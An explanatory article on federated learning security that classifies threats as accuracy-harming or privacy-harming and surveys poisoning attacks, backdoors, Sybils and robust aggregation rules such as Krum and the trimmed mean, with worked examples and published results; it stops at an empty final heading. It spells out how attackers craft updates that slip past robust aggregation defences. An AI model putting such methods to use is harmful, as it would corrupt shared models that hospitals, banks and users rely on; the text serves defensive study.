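# Threats to accuracy and threats to privacy in federated learning: how to classify, assess and defend against both

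## How federated learning works and who can attack it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each owner trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting change to a coordinator, which combines the changes into a new shared model. The cycle then repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had mobile phones in mind, since the text people type and the photographs they take are useful for training but often private. Hospitals and banks also use the method. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) gives medical records as a classic case, because there may be many patients in total, but their records are held in separate health systems that cannot easily pool them.

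Keeping the data with the participants leaves two dangers. A participant can send back a harmful change to the model, since nobody else can inspect the data behind it. The change also carries traces of that data, so whoever receives it may be able to infer what the data contained. Defences against these two dangers tend to conflict, because catching a harmful change usually means examining each one, while protecting the data usually means hiding the changes or making them less precise.

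### One round of training

The server is the coordinator, the clients are the participants, and a client's update is what it sends back to the server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical round in five steps.

1. The server picks some of the eligible clients. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
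2. Those clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data and works out its update.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them, dropping stragglers once enough clients have reported.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model.

The usual rule for combining updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, write it in this form:

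G_t = G_(t−1) + Σ w_i × update_i

Here G_t is the shared model after round t, and w_i is client i's share of all the records that the round's clients hold, so a client with more data has more influence on the result. Suppose one parameter is 1.00, and three clients with 100, 300 and 600 records return updates of +0.2, −0.1 and +0.3. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.02 − 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.17, so the new value is 1.17. The server does the same for every parameter. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) put the practical limit for models trained on phones at roughly 10 to 20 million parameters.

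In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), an older and simpler scheme, each client sends the server a single gradient. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the model's error on the client's data rises fastest. The server averages the gradients with the same weights and moves the model one step in the opposite direction. Under FedAvg, a client takes many such steps by itself and then sends the total change. McMahan and colleagues calculate the number of steps as E × n / B, where n is the number of records, E the number of passes over them and B the number of records in each batch. A client that makes 20 passes over 600 records in batches of 50 takes 240 steps before sending one update. FedSGD is the special case with one pass and all the records in one batch.

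The extra local work saves communication, which is the scarce resource on phones. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised gradient descent. The difference also matters to defenders, because an attack that recovers data from a FedSGD update may not work on a FedAvg update. A FedSGD update is one gradient computed on a model the server knows, whereas a FedAvg update combines many steps, and the server never receives the intermediate results.

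Averaging separately trained neural networks does not necessarily produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise digits, each on a separate sample of 600 images. Their average performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this effect, so every client in a round starts from the same model. Every client, honest or not, therefore receives a complete copy of the current model.

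### Phones and institutions

Federations come in two main sizes. In a cross-device federation, the clients are consumer devices, possibly billions of them. Avent and colleagues put the typical number in a round at 50 to 5,000. Most devices are unavailable at any given moment, and 5% or more of those in a round will probably drop out. In a cross-silo federation, the clients are institutions, typically between 2 and 100. They are almost always available, and the server can identify them by name.

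Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google's older, round-based system trained a Japanese model for the Gboard phone keyboard in a cross-device run lasting 38 days, with 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices each. Of the 35.5 million devices that became available in that time, 8.5 million contributed. The run had 19.5 million places to fill, so a contributing device took part a little more than twice on average, but selection favoured devices that were available often or when few others were.

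In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) simulated a cross-silo federation of five banks, each with 200,000 synthetic payment records and a different mix of fraud. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Models that the banks trained alone averaged 0.643. FedAvg reached 0.903, close to the 0.925 of a model trained on all the data in one place. Much of the gain came from detecting kinds of fraud that were absent from a bank's own records. Roth and colleagues assumed that all participants were honest and did not test poisoning, the corruption of training by a participant, so the result is good evidence only for what an honest federation can achieve.

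Avent and colleagues warn that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant in a cross-device federation but have an enormous impact in a cross-silo one. Each of five equally large banks carries a fifth of the weight in every round. A phone in Google's run supplied one of 6,500 updates in each round it joined, and it joined only a handful of the 3,000 rounds.

### Why honest updates differ

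Data in a federation is usually heterogeneous, meaning that its distribution differs from client to client. In the notation of Avent and colleagues, client i draws its examples from its own distribution P_i(x, y), where x is the input (say, an image) and y the label (what the image shows), and these distributions can diverge in several ways:

- Some labels are common at one client and absent at another. Photographs of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos.
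- The inputs vary although the labelling rule is the same, as with people who write the same words in different hands.
- The same label covers different-looking things. A parked car in winter is under snow in some regions only.
- The same input deserves different labels, since two people may continue the same half-typed sentence differently.
- One client has far more data than another.

The mix of data also changes with the time of day. Phones tend to qualify for training at night, when they are charging, so different parts of the world supply data at different hours. Most experiments imitate only the first kind of difference, by splitting an existing dataset by label, and Avent and colleagues consider the true pattern in real federations an open question. This is a reason for caution about defences tested only on such artificial splits.

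Heterogeneity in clients' data makes attacks hard to recognise. In the worked example, the client with 300 records returned −0.1 while the other two returned positive numbers. That number alone is not enough to tell whether the client is an attacker or a hospital with unusual patients. A rule that discards unusual updates will also exclude some honest clients, likely those with data the others lack.

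Everything above applies to clients that hold the same kind of record about different people. In vertical federated learning, clients hold different features of the same people, as a bank and a shop in one city might. These clients exchange intermediate results of the computation rather than updates to a shared model.

### Four positions for an attacker

What an attacker can do depends on their position in the system. The table combines the threat models of Avent and colleagues with two later surveys, *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning* (Hayashitani, Mori and Teranishi, 2024) and *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024).

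| Position | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Its own data, and the shared model in each round it joins | Its own training data and its own update |
| Server | Every client's update in every round, unless a further defence hides them, and every version of the model | If honest-but-curious, nothing; if malicious, the model it sends out, the choice of clients and the way it combines updates |
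| Network eavesdropper | Models and updates in transit, if they travel unencrypted | Nothing by listening alone; someone who can also intercept messages can alter or replace them |
| User of the finished model | The model's answers, and its parameters too if the user can extract them from a device | Only the inputs to the finished model |

Clients are the most obvious source of poisoning, since each controls its own data and update. They can also threaten privacy, because the shared model reflects every client's data and a client that joins several rounds can watch the model change. *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data* (Wilson, Yue and colleagues, 2024) showed that a client that follows all the rules can reconstruct other clients' images.

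The server sees more than any other participant, and the most important distinction between server attackers is whether they follow the protocol. An honest-but-curious server follows it correctly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Daly and colleagues (2024) explain that this models a real situation in which an intruder can store and study all the incoming data but cannot deploy new code. A malicious server departs from the protocol. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), a paper on hiding individual updates from the server, gives the example of a server that sends different parameters to different clients to learn about their data from how their updates differ.

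Many published guarantees hold only against an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn private information from what it receives. *Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey of attacks that reconstruct training data from updates, found that earlier surveys had concentrated on this kind of server, although malicious servers and clients can violate privacy far more severely. A malicious service provider may also run fake clients, and Daly and colleagues describe protection against this as an open problem for systems that use cryptography to hide individual updates. A privacy claim is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the attacker's position, how many clients the attacker controls, and whether the server follows the protocol.

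The eavesdropper is the easiest of the four to deal with, because ordinary encryption of the connection hides most of what an eavesdropper could see. Encryption doesn't prevent attacks by users of the finished model, who have legitimate access to it. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), an explainer from a British government body on data ethics, separates attacks on the updates during training from attacks on the model afterwards, and notes that attacks on the model remain possible even when nothing leaks during training. Engineers and analysts fall between the two cases, since they may see a series of intermediate models, depending on what the system releases to them.

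In Google's newest system, which Daly and colleagues described in 2026, phones upload encrypted training data for Gboard instead of computing updates themselves. Only programs listed in a public log can process the data, and they run inside protected server hardware that the operator cannot access. A malicious client can still corrupt its data but can no longer choose its update. The privacy of the raw data now depends on the hardware, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that current hardware of this type has known security limitations. Avent and colleagues had argued in 2019 for sending updates rather than raw examples to such hardware, because less would leak if the protection failed.

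### Three kinds of defence

Robust aggregation replaces the plain weighted average with a rule that limits how far a minority of bad updates can move the model. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. Differential privacy guarantees that one record or one client can change the probability of any result only within a set bound. A system achieves this by capping the size of each contribution and adding random noise.

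Robust aggregation protects the model, while the other two protect the data. Data protection has so far been more common in practice. Chen and colleagues compared fourteen federated learning platforms from industry and universities and found that all of them offer some privacy technique, but only three list a robust aggregation rule. Combining the two kinds of protection takes more than enabling both. In the worked example, secure aggregation would show the server only the combined +0.17, which shields all three clients but also hides that one of them sent an update in the opposite direction.

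## Sorting threats by harm: lost accuracy or leaked data

Utility-centric threats to a federation make the shared model perform worse or misbehave, while privacy-centric threats let someone learn about the participants' data. Li and colleagues organise their survey around this distinction. They count any deliberate misbehaviour as an attack if it could harm the model's performance or the participants' privacy.

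Since the classes describe harm, the attacker's technique and motive do not affect where a threat belongs. Three questions are enough to place most attacks:

1. What is the loss? Wrong answers from the model make a threat utility-centric. Disclosure of something about the training data makes it privacy-centric.
2. Who suffers it? Wrong answers harm the people who rely on the model. Disclosure harms the people whom the records describe, who may never use the model, and sometimes the institution that holds the records.
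3. What would the operator notice? The operator is the organisation that runs the server. It can measure the model's accuracy, but a leak does not lower accuracy.

A threat's class depends only on whether it causes lost accuracy or leaked data. The other two answers help a defender decide how serious the threat is and whether monitoring could reveal it.

| Threat | The loss | Who suffers it | What the operator would notice | Class |
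|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted poisoning: corrupting training to lower accuracy in general | Accuracy on all kinds of input | Everyone who relies on the model | Falling accuracy, or training that never settles | Utility |
| Backdoor: poisoning that affects only inputs the attacker chose | Correct answers on those inputs | People affected by those answers | Usually nothing in ordinary accuracy tests | Utility |
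| Free-riding: taking the model without doing the training | Some accuracy, and a fair exchange between clients | Clients that did the work | Little, unless it examines each client's contribution | Utility |
| Evasion at prediction time: altering an input so that the finished model misjudges it | The correct answer on that input | Whoever relies on that answer | Isolated errors in use, and nothing during training | Utility |
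| Gradient inversion: reconstructing training records from an update | Secrecy of the records | People in the records, and the client that held them | Nothing, if the attacker only observes | Privacy |
| Membership inference: deciding whether a given record was in the training data | Secrecy of one person's inclusion | That person | Perhaps unusual queries to the model | Privacy |
| Property inference: learning a general feature of a client's data | Secrecy of a fact about a group | The client, or the group | Perhaps unusual queries to the model | Privacy |

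Untargeted poisoning is the only one of the seven threats that an operator can expect to catch with ordinary accuracy tests. In gradient inversion, the attacker may be the operator itself, because the server receives the clients' updates, so clients need protection that works even if the operator is dishonest.

### Free-riding

A free-rider wants the finished model, or a payment for taking part, without contributing its share. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, distinguish clients that have no data or computing power from "selfish" ones that have both and hold them back. Some clients train honestly in the early rounds and stop later, which makes them harder to detect, according to *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026). Li and colleagues also count clients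 that train on a small dataset and claim it is a large one.

The worked example of federated averaging shows how this does damage. Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 records moved a parameter by +0.17. If the client with 100 records returns the model unchanged, it contributes zero instead of 0.02, and the parameter moves by 0.15. If that client also claims to have 1,000 records, its weight rises to 1,000/1,900, or about 0.53, and the parameter moves by only 0.08. The honest clients lose almost half their influence, even though the dishonest client made no change to the model it returned.

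Training usually still converges with free-riders, but *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) warns of a worse model and unfair treatment of legitimate participants. Free-riding is therefore a utility-centric threat, though often a mild one in which the unfairness may matter more than the lost accuracy. In *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022) put free-riders next to untargeted poisoners because a client sending random updates has the same effect whether it is lazy or hostile. That reasoning covers only random updates. Free-riders may instead keep returning the model unchanged, which can also make it perform worse, according to Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues.

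*FedThief* (2025) describes an attack more harmful than ordinary free-riding, in which clients upload incorrect parameters and privately work out the correct ones, so they keep a good model while everyone else gets a bad one. The motive is selfish, as in free-riding, but defenders should treat the attack as poisoning because it does the same harm.

### Fake clients and intercepted messages

Sybils are multiple clients under one attacker's control, usually fake identities. In *Threats to Federated Learning*, Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020) also include real participants whom the attacker has already compromised. Li and colleagues list Sybils as a threat to utility, and a well-known experiment supports this. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues report that two Sybils made a digit-recognition model misread 96.2% of 1s as 7s. A Sybil attack multiplies the influence of whatever the fake clients send but,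 as Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also point out, it is not in itself poisoning.

Fake clients can also help an attacker breach privacy. Suppose secure aggregation shows the server only the total of +0.17, but the server secretly runs the clients with 100 and 300 records. It knows they contributed 0.02 and −0.03, so it can subtract both from the total to get the remaining client's exact contribution, 0.18. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues include this kind of collusion in their threat model, where an attacker controls the server and some clients to learn about the others.

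An intruder on the network can also threaten either accuracy or privacy. Li and colleagues class interference with messages as a threat to utility and eavesdropping as a threat to privacy, although one intruder on one connection could do both. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) describes intruders who cause leakage or poisoning by reading updates, replaying old ones or substituting their own. Even cutting bandwidth and delaying replies can significantly degrade training, according to an experiment that Li and colleagues cite. Eavesdropping alone can help with either kind of attack, because intercepted updates can be used to reconstruct data and also show a poisoner what honest updates look like.

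Sybils (fake clients), interception and eavesdropping are means of attack, so a threat assessment should list each of them with both possible harms, lost accuracy and leaked data. Defences against these attacks are useful against both harms. Identity checks make fake clients harder to create, while encryption and signed updates hinder intruders. Dang and colleagues caution that a secure channel does not stop a malicious client that has logged in properly.

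### Where evasion belongs

Li and colleagues list evasion as a threat to utility in their overview table, but discuss it in detail at the start of their section on privacy. In their main example, researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier GoogLeNet then labelled the animal a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

The attack here produces a wrong label, which harms whoever relies on it, but reveals nothing about the photographs that trained the classifier. Evasion is therefore utility-centric, and the overview table is right. The privacy section itself supports this reading, because Li and colleagues leave evasion out of their list of privacy attackers' objectives there. The word "inference" may have contributed to the confusion, since researchers use it both for working out private facts and for the stage at which a finished model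 makes predictions.

An evasion attack can resemble a privacy attack, because an attacker without a copy of the model has to learn about it by sending many queries, as many privacy attacks do. But the evasion attacker is learning how the model behaves in order to cause an error. In a federation, the attacker may not need these queries. Lyu and colleagues point out that a malicious client already has a copy of the model, so it can prepare an evasion attack with complete knowledge of its target.

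An example that is harder to classify comes from vertical federated learning, where the parties combine their different features to make joint predictions. Li and colleagues describe an attack in which one party crafts its share of the input to outweigh everyone else's. The joint prediction is then wrong, and the other parties may earn less because they appear to contribute less. This attack is also utility-centric because it doesn't disclose any data.

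### Other ways to divide the threats

Lyu and colleagues divide threats by technique, into poisoning and inference. This is close to a division by harm, since in their scheme all poisoning targets the model and all inference targets the training data. However, they deliberately leave out attacks at prediction time, so the scheme doesn't cover evasion. They also list the server as the only party able to recover actual training inputs and labels, which is out of date since the 2024 demonstration that clients can reconstruct one another's images. That is a good reason to leave the attacker's position out of the definition of a class.

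Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues divide threats by purpose: attacks on the federated model are meant to change its behaviour, and privacy attacks are meant to infer sensitive information from the learning process. They count evasion as an attack on the model, although they acknowledge that it generally does not modify the model. Sorting by harm avoids this problem, because a wrong answer is a loss of accuracy whether or not anyone has altered the model.

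The US standards agency NIST uses three main classes of attack in the current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). An availability attack disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. An integrity attack makes the model produce predictions that suit the attacker. A privacy attack leaks restricted information. Availability and integrity together roughly make up the utility-centric class. Untargeted poisoning falls under availability, while backdoors and evasion fall under integrity. Model poisoning, the direct manipulation of updates or parameters, appears under both because it can serve either purpose. Abad, Picek and colleagues (2022) had already applied much the same three classes to federated learning in *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning*, calling the third "confidentiality".

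NIST's privacy class differs from the privacy-centric class in two ways. First, it includes model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model's parameters or design. This harms the model's owner but reveals nothing about participants' data unless the attacker then studies the copy. Second, Vassilev and colleagues concentrate on leaks from models already in use, whatever the training method. An assessor who used only their taxonomy could overlook gradient inversion, which exploits the updates that clients send during training.

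### What two classes hide

Backdoors are the best argument for NIST's extra class. A two-way division groups them with untargeted poisoning, although the two look quite different to an operator. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues imagine a face-recognition system that admits anyone wearing a polka-dot bow. It still recognises residents as well as before. If two of the 10,000 photographs in a test set show strangers in such bows, a backdoor that always works lowers measured accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points.

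Backdoors, like privacy attacks, leave accuracy intact, so an operator who reads "utility-centric" as "visible in the accuracy figures" will miss them. Dang and colleagues recommend reporting the attack success rate alongside ordinary accuracy. For a backdoor, this rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the backdoor works.

Researchers also define the types of poisoning differently. Vassilev and colleagues separate targeted poisoning, which affects a few particular inputs, from backdoor poisoning, which affects any input that carries a chosen pattern. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms. A vendor that claims its product resists backdoors may therefore have tested it against only one of the two attacks.

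Some attacks do both kinds of harm, for instance when poisoning makes a model leak more about its training data. Other misuse fits neither class. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe colluding clients that make small changes to the model's parameters to pass messages to one another. This turns the federation into a secret communication channel without necessarily reducing the model's accuracy or leaking training data.

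### Opposite assumptions about whom to trust

A defender has to consider the two classes together because researchers working on one often trust the party that researchers working on the other suspect. Defences against poisoning usually require someone to examine the updates. In most designs this is the server, which Li and colleagues observe is generally assumed to be honest. That assumption can justify giving the server a lot of access. In *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection*, for example, the server sees every update and can ask clients to upload additional information about their training.

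Much privacy research instead assumes a curious or compromised server and clients that follow the rules. Secure aggregation protects clients from such a server, but it does not check whether their updates are sensible. Dang and colleagues point out more generally that encrypting an update does not make its content correct. Lyu and colleagues list clients as possible attackers in three of their four kinds of privacy attack, so the division between the two fields is not absolute.

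Either assumption may be reasonable in a particular federation, but a defence adopted where its assumption is false may give the attacker more power. In a federation of five banks like the one in the fraud-detection experiment, the banks may fear that one of them is compromised and let the coordinator inspect every update. A dishonest coordinator could then try to reconstruct payment records from those updates. If the banks instead fear the coordinator and adopt secure aggregation, a compromised bank could send a harmful update without anyone seeing it.

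Li and colleagues rate eleven kinds of defence against each threat, and the ratings reflect this division. In their ratings, robust aggregation has some effect on poisoning but none on inference or inversion, while differential privacy has some effect on inference and inversion but none on poisoning. The rating of differential privacy against poisoning is too harsh, since Vassilev and colleagues judge that clipping and differential privacy can reduce model poisoning to some extent, usually with some loss of accuracy. A defence built for one class of threat can therefore help a little against the other, but it can't replace a defence designed for that class.

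Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues state that only 1 of 16 surveys attempts to cover both security and privacy, yet their own comparison lists several earlier surveys as covering attacks and defences of both kinds, so it is debatable how far researchers have neglected the combination. The gap is clearer in the defences themselves. Li and colleagues say that most address a single issue, and warn that simply combining them may create new openings for attack. For example, noise added to protect privacy makes honest updates differ more from one another, so a harmful update is harder to distinguish from them.

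## Judging attacks that lower overall accuracy

Untargeted poisoning lowers the shared model's overall accuracy. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a company that attacks a competitor's federation. Such an attack can be hard to notice, even though ordinary accuracy tests should reveal it. In the paper's experiments, the training error kept falling until it settled, even though the attackers interfered in every round. The final model was worse than it would have been without the attack, but an operator training for a new task may have no earlier result to compare it with.

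Poor accuracy doesn't prove an attack. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta et al., 2026) points out that structural conditions, not only malicious clients, can impair a model. An assessor therefore needs to know how much damage an attacker could do without standing out from honest clients whose data differ.

### Falsified records and falsified updates

A client can poison the model by training on falsified records (data poisoning) or by falsifying the update itself (model poisoning). The standard form of data poisoning is label flipping, in which the client changes only the labels on its records and then trains normally. Fang and colleagues replace label l with L − l − 1, where L is the number of classes and the labels start at 0. With ten digits, every 0 is labeled 9 and every 1 is labeled 8.

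Data poisoning is usually the weaker method, because the attacker can send only updates that training on some set of records would produce. Fang and colleagues also tried a much more elaborate version, using ten days of computing on a graphics processor to produce 240 poisoned images. These raised a model's error from 10% to 16% when added to 6,000 ordinary images in one place. They raised it by only one or two percentage points when spread over 20 of 100 clients in a federation that used a robust aggregation rule. Label flipping did more harm in some tests, as the results below show. It also remains possible in systems like Google's newest one, where clients no longer choose their updates.

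Model poisoning removes that restriction. The simplest version is sign reversal, which *CoSIFL* (2025) describes as training normally and then multiplying the gradient by a negative number before sending it. This pushes the model towards higher error, and a multiplier of larger magnitude pushes it further.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single malicious client can force any weighted average of client updates to take any value. To make the average equal U, the attacker subtracts the other clients' weighted updates from U, divides the remainder by its own weight, and sends the result as its update. An attacker that can't see the other updates can't hit a chosen value exactly, but it can still ruin the model with a very large update.

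### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, through fault or malice. The experiments below repeatedly use three robust aggregation rules designed to resist such clients: the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Suppose n clients send updates x_1 to x_n, each a list of d numbers, and at most f clients are Byzantine.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle value:

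g_k = median of x_1k, x_2k, …, x_nk

Here x_ik is client i's value for parameter k, and g_k is the combined value. With an even number of clients, the rule averages the two middle values.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also works through the parameters one at a time. It sorts the n values, drops the b largest and the b smallest, and averages the rest:

g_k = (sum of the remaining values) / (n − 2b)

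Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, compares whole updates. It gives each client a score:

s(i) = sum of ‖x_i − x_j‖² over the n − f − 2 updates closest to x_i

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. Krum adopts only the update with the lowest score. The score counts only the nearest neighbours in order to prevent an attack that Blanchard and colleagues describe. If it included every distance, some attackers could send remote updates that drag the centre of the whole group away from the honest clients, and one more attacker could then send an update at that false centre and have it selected.

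Krum is vulnerable in large models because an attacker can change one parameter greatly without adding much to the total distance. Bulyan, a later rule, addresses this by using Krum repeatedly to choose a set of updates and then applying a form of trimmed mean to them.

| Rule | Condition for its guarantee | Most bad clients out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | No bad clients | 0 |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 48 |
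| Median | f < n/2 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | f ≤ b < n/2 | 49, if the operator sets b that high |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 24 |

These figures show when a proof of convergence or bounded error can apply, given further assumptions about the data and the model, but they don't guarantee that accuracy will stay close to normal with 48 attackers. Krum and the trimmed mean also require the operator to guess the number of bad clients in advance. Fang and colleagues found that trimming more values weakened their attack but slightly raised the error when nobody was attacking. Each of the rules requires access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

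### Ten updates to one parameter

Suppose eight honest clients with equal weight send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, which average 1.0. Two attackers send −10. The plain mean of all ten is (8 − 20)/10 = −1.2, so the model moves in the wrong direction. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end discards both attackers' values along with 1.1 and 1.2. The remaining six values average 0.95, close to the honest clients' average.

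If the honest clients disagree more, they might send −1.9, −0.9, −0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 2.1, which have a mean of 0.1. Both attackers send −1.74, which is less extreme than one of the honest values. The trimmed mean drops −1.9 and one of the −1.74s at the bottom, and 1.1 and 2.1 at the top. The remaining values, −1.74, −0.9, −0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1, average about −0.37. The model again moves in the wrong direction, although no value looks suspicious.

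The attackers' value of −1.74 is 1.5 standard deviations below the honest mean. The table also shows the same attack on the clients that agree, where 1.5 standard deviations below the mean is 0.82.

| Rule | Honest clients agree; attackers send −10 | Honest clients agree; attackers send 0.82 | Honest clients disagree; attackers send −1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of honest updates alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
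| Plain mean of all ten | −1.2 | 0.96 | −0.27 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.37 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.40 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.90 | −0.90 |

The honest values in the last column are ten times as spread out as in the middle one, and the hidden attack moves every rule's result ten times as far. The spread of honest updates therefore determines how much harm a hidden attacker can do. Whether the attack reverses the model's direction also depends on the size of the honest step. If the widely spread values had averaged 1.0 instead of 0.1, the trimmed mean would have been 0.53, which is too small a step but still in the right direction.

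Krum's result in the last column is odd because −0.9 came from an honest client. The attackers placed their updates on one side of the group, which made an honest update on that side look typical, so they didn't need Krum to choose one of their own.

Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum also compares the step with the spread. It requires the true gradient to be longer than the typical distance of an honest update from it, multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f. For ten clients with two attackers, that factor is 6. When the honest clients agree, the condition holds, because 6 × 0.12 is about 0.7 and the honest mean is 1.0. It fails when they disagree, because 6 × 1.22 is about 7.3 and the mean is only 0.1. The condition also becomes harder to meet near the end of training, because the average step shrinks towards zero while the clients may still disagree.

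### Experiments with attackers that blend in

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced the hidden attack used in the example. Earlier defences had assumed that an attacker must make large changes to do damage. In this attack, the bad clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter from their own honest training, then all send the same value, a little way from the mean. They control the median if enough honest clients send values even further from the mean in the same direction. If 24 of 50 clients are bad, two such honest clients are enough, and with normally distributed values the attackers can shift each parameter by 1.75 standard deviations.

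Baruch and colleagues tested a smaller shift of one standard deviation on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They divided the data among 51 clients, about 20% of them malicious. The model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The attack reduced this by 28% with the plain mean, 45% with the trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. These must be relative falls, since 66 percentage points is more than the original accuracy. Accuracy with Krum was therefore roughly 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

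Plain averaging did best, as in the last column of the example. It dilutes a small shift among all the clients, while the robust rules discard honest values that would have balanced it. A robust rule can therefore increase the damage from an attack it wasn't built for. Plain averaging is still not a good alternative, because a single large update can defeat it. The result is especially worrying because the clients held random portions of one dataset, so their honest updates differed much less than those of real hospitals or phones might.

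Fang and colleagues designed their updates for particular rules. Against the trimmed mean and the median, the bad clients send values at or just beyond the largest or smallest honest value, whichever works against the model's progress. Against Krum, one bad client sends the most harmful update they can find that the rule would still select, and the others send near-copies to make it look well supported. The experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them bad, with labels distributed unevenly between groups of clients. The table gives the error of neural networks on handwritten digits and on tissue images from bowel cancer patients.

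| Images | Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Designed updates, attacker knows only its own clients | Designed updates, attacker knows every client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Digits | Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Digits | Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |
| Tissue | Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% | 81% |
| Tissue | Trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% | 69% |
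| Tissue | Median | 17% | 17% | 57% | 63% |

Designed updates did far more damage than label flipping, but label flipping more than doubled the trimmed mean's error on tissue images, so a hospital federation shouldn't dismiss it. In the "no attack" column, plain averaging had an error of 4% on digits and 9% on tissue. Krum more than tripled the tissue error even without an attack, presumably because it discards every client's update except one. For a medical model, that could be a greater loss of accuracy than the risk of attack justifies.

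When Fang and colleagues made the clients' data more uneven, the error rose under most attacks. They attribute the rise to more diverse honest models, which leave more room for an attacker. Krum was the exception, with errors that went up and down.

They also tested a defence that uses 100 labelled examples held by the server. The server calculates the new model with and without each client's update, then removes the updates that appear to harm performance on those examples the most. This reduced the error under attack from 23% to 12% for the trimmed mean on a simpler model for digits, the same as without an attack. For Krum, it only reduced the error from 72% to 58%, or to 48% with a second check.

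*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) then showed a simple way round this defence. If all the attackers send enormous updates, the robust rule discards them in both calculations, so removing any one of them makes almost no difference. The attackers therefore receive nearly the same scores as honest clients, and some of their updates get through. In the paper's tests, this reduced the model to random guessing.

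The Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks start from an estimate of the honest average and push it as far as possible in a harmful direction. Min-Max keeps the false update's greatest distance from any honest update within the greatest distance between two honest ones. Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead. In the one-parameter example with widely spread clients, the honest values range from −1.9 to 2.1, so Min-Max would allow an attacker to send −1.9. The attacker has a further advantage in a real model, because honest updates scatter in thousands of directions while the attacker can put the same total distance into a single harmful one.

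Keeping the server's aggregation rule secret offers little protection. When 20% of clients were malicious and couldn't see honest clients' updates, an attack designed without knowledge of the rule lowered a CIFAR10 model's accuracy by 44.5 points, and one designed for the rule lowered it by 45.6. The attack by Baruch and colleagues lowered accuracy by 30.0 points, and the one by Fang and colleagues by 11.8.

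In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests on digits, Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, whereas in the original experiment it raised error from 6% to as much as 23%. The models differed, but the data probably explain much of the gap, since Shejwalkar and Houmansadr gave their clients similar data and the original clients held uneven data. A vendor's results on evenly divided data may therefore be a poor guide to how a federation of dissimilar institutions would fare.

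Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a stronger defence, called divide-and-conquer. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the updates that lie furthest along it. On CIFAR10, it cut the worst loss of accuracy from 36.8 points to 6.1, even against an attack designed to beat it. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that honest clients' data come from one distribution. On naturally uneven handwriting data from 3,400 people, it clearly outperformed older rules only when the attacker knew nothing about the honest updates.

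### What no aggregation rule can do

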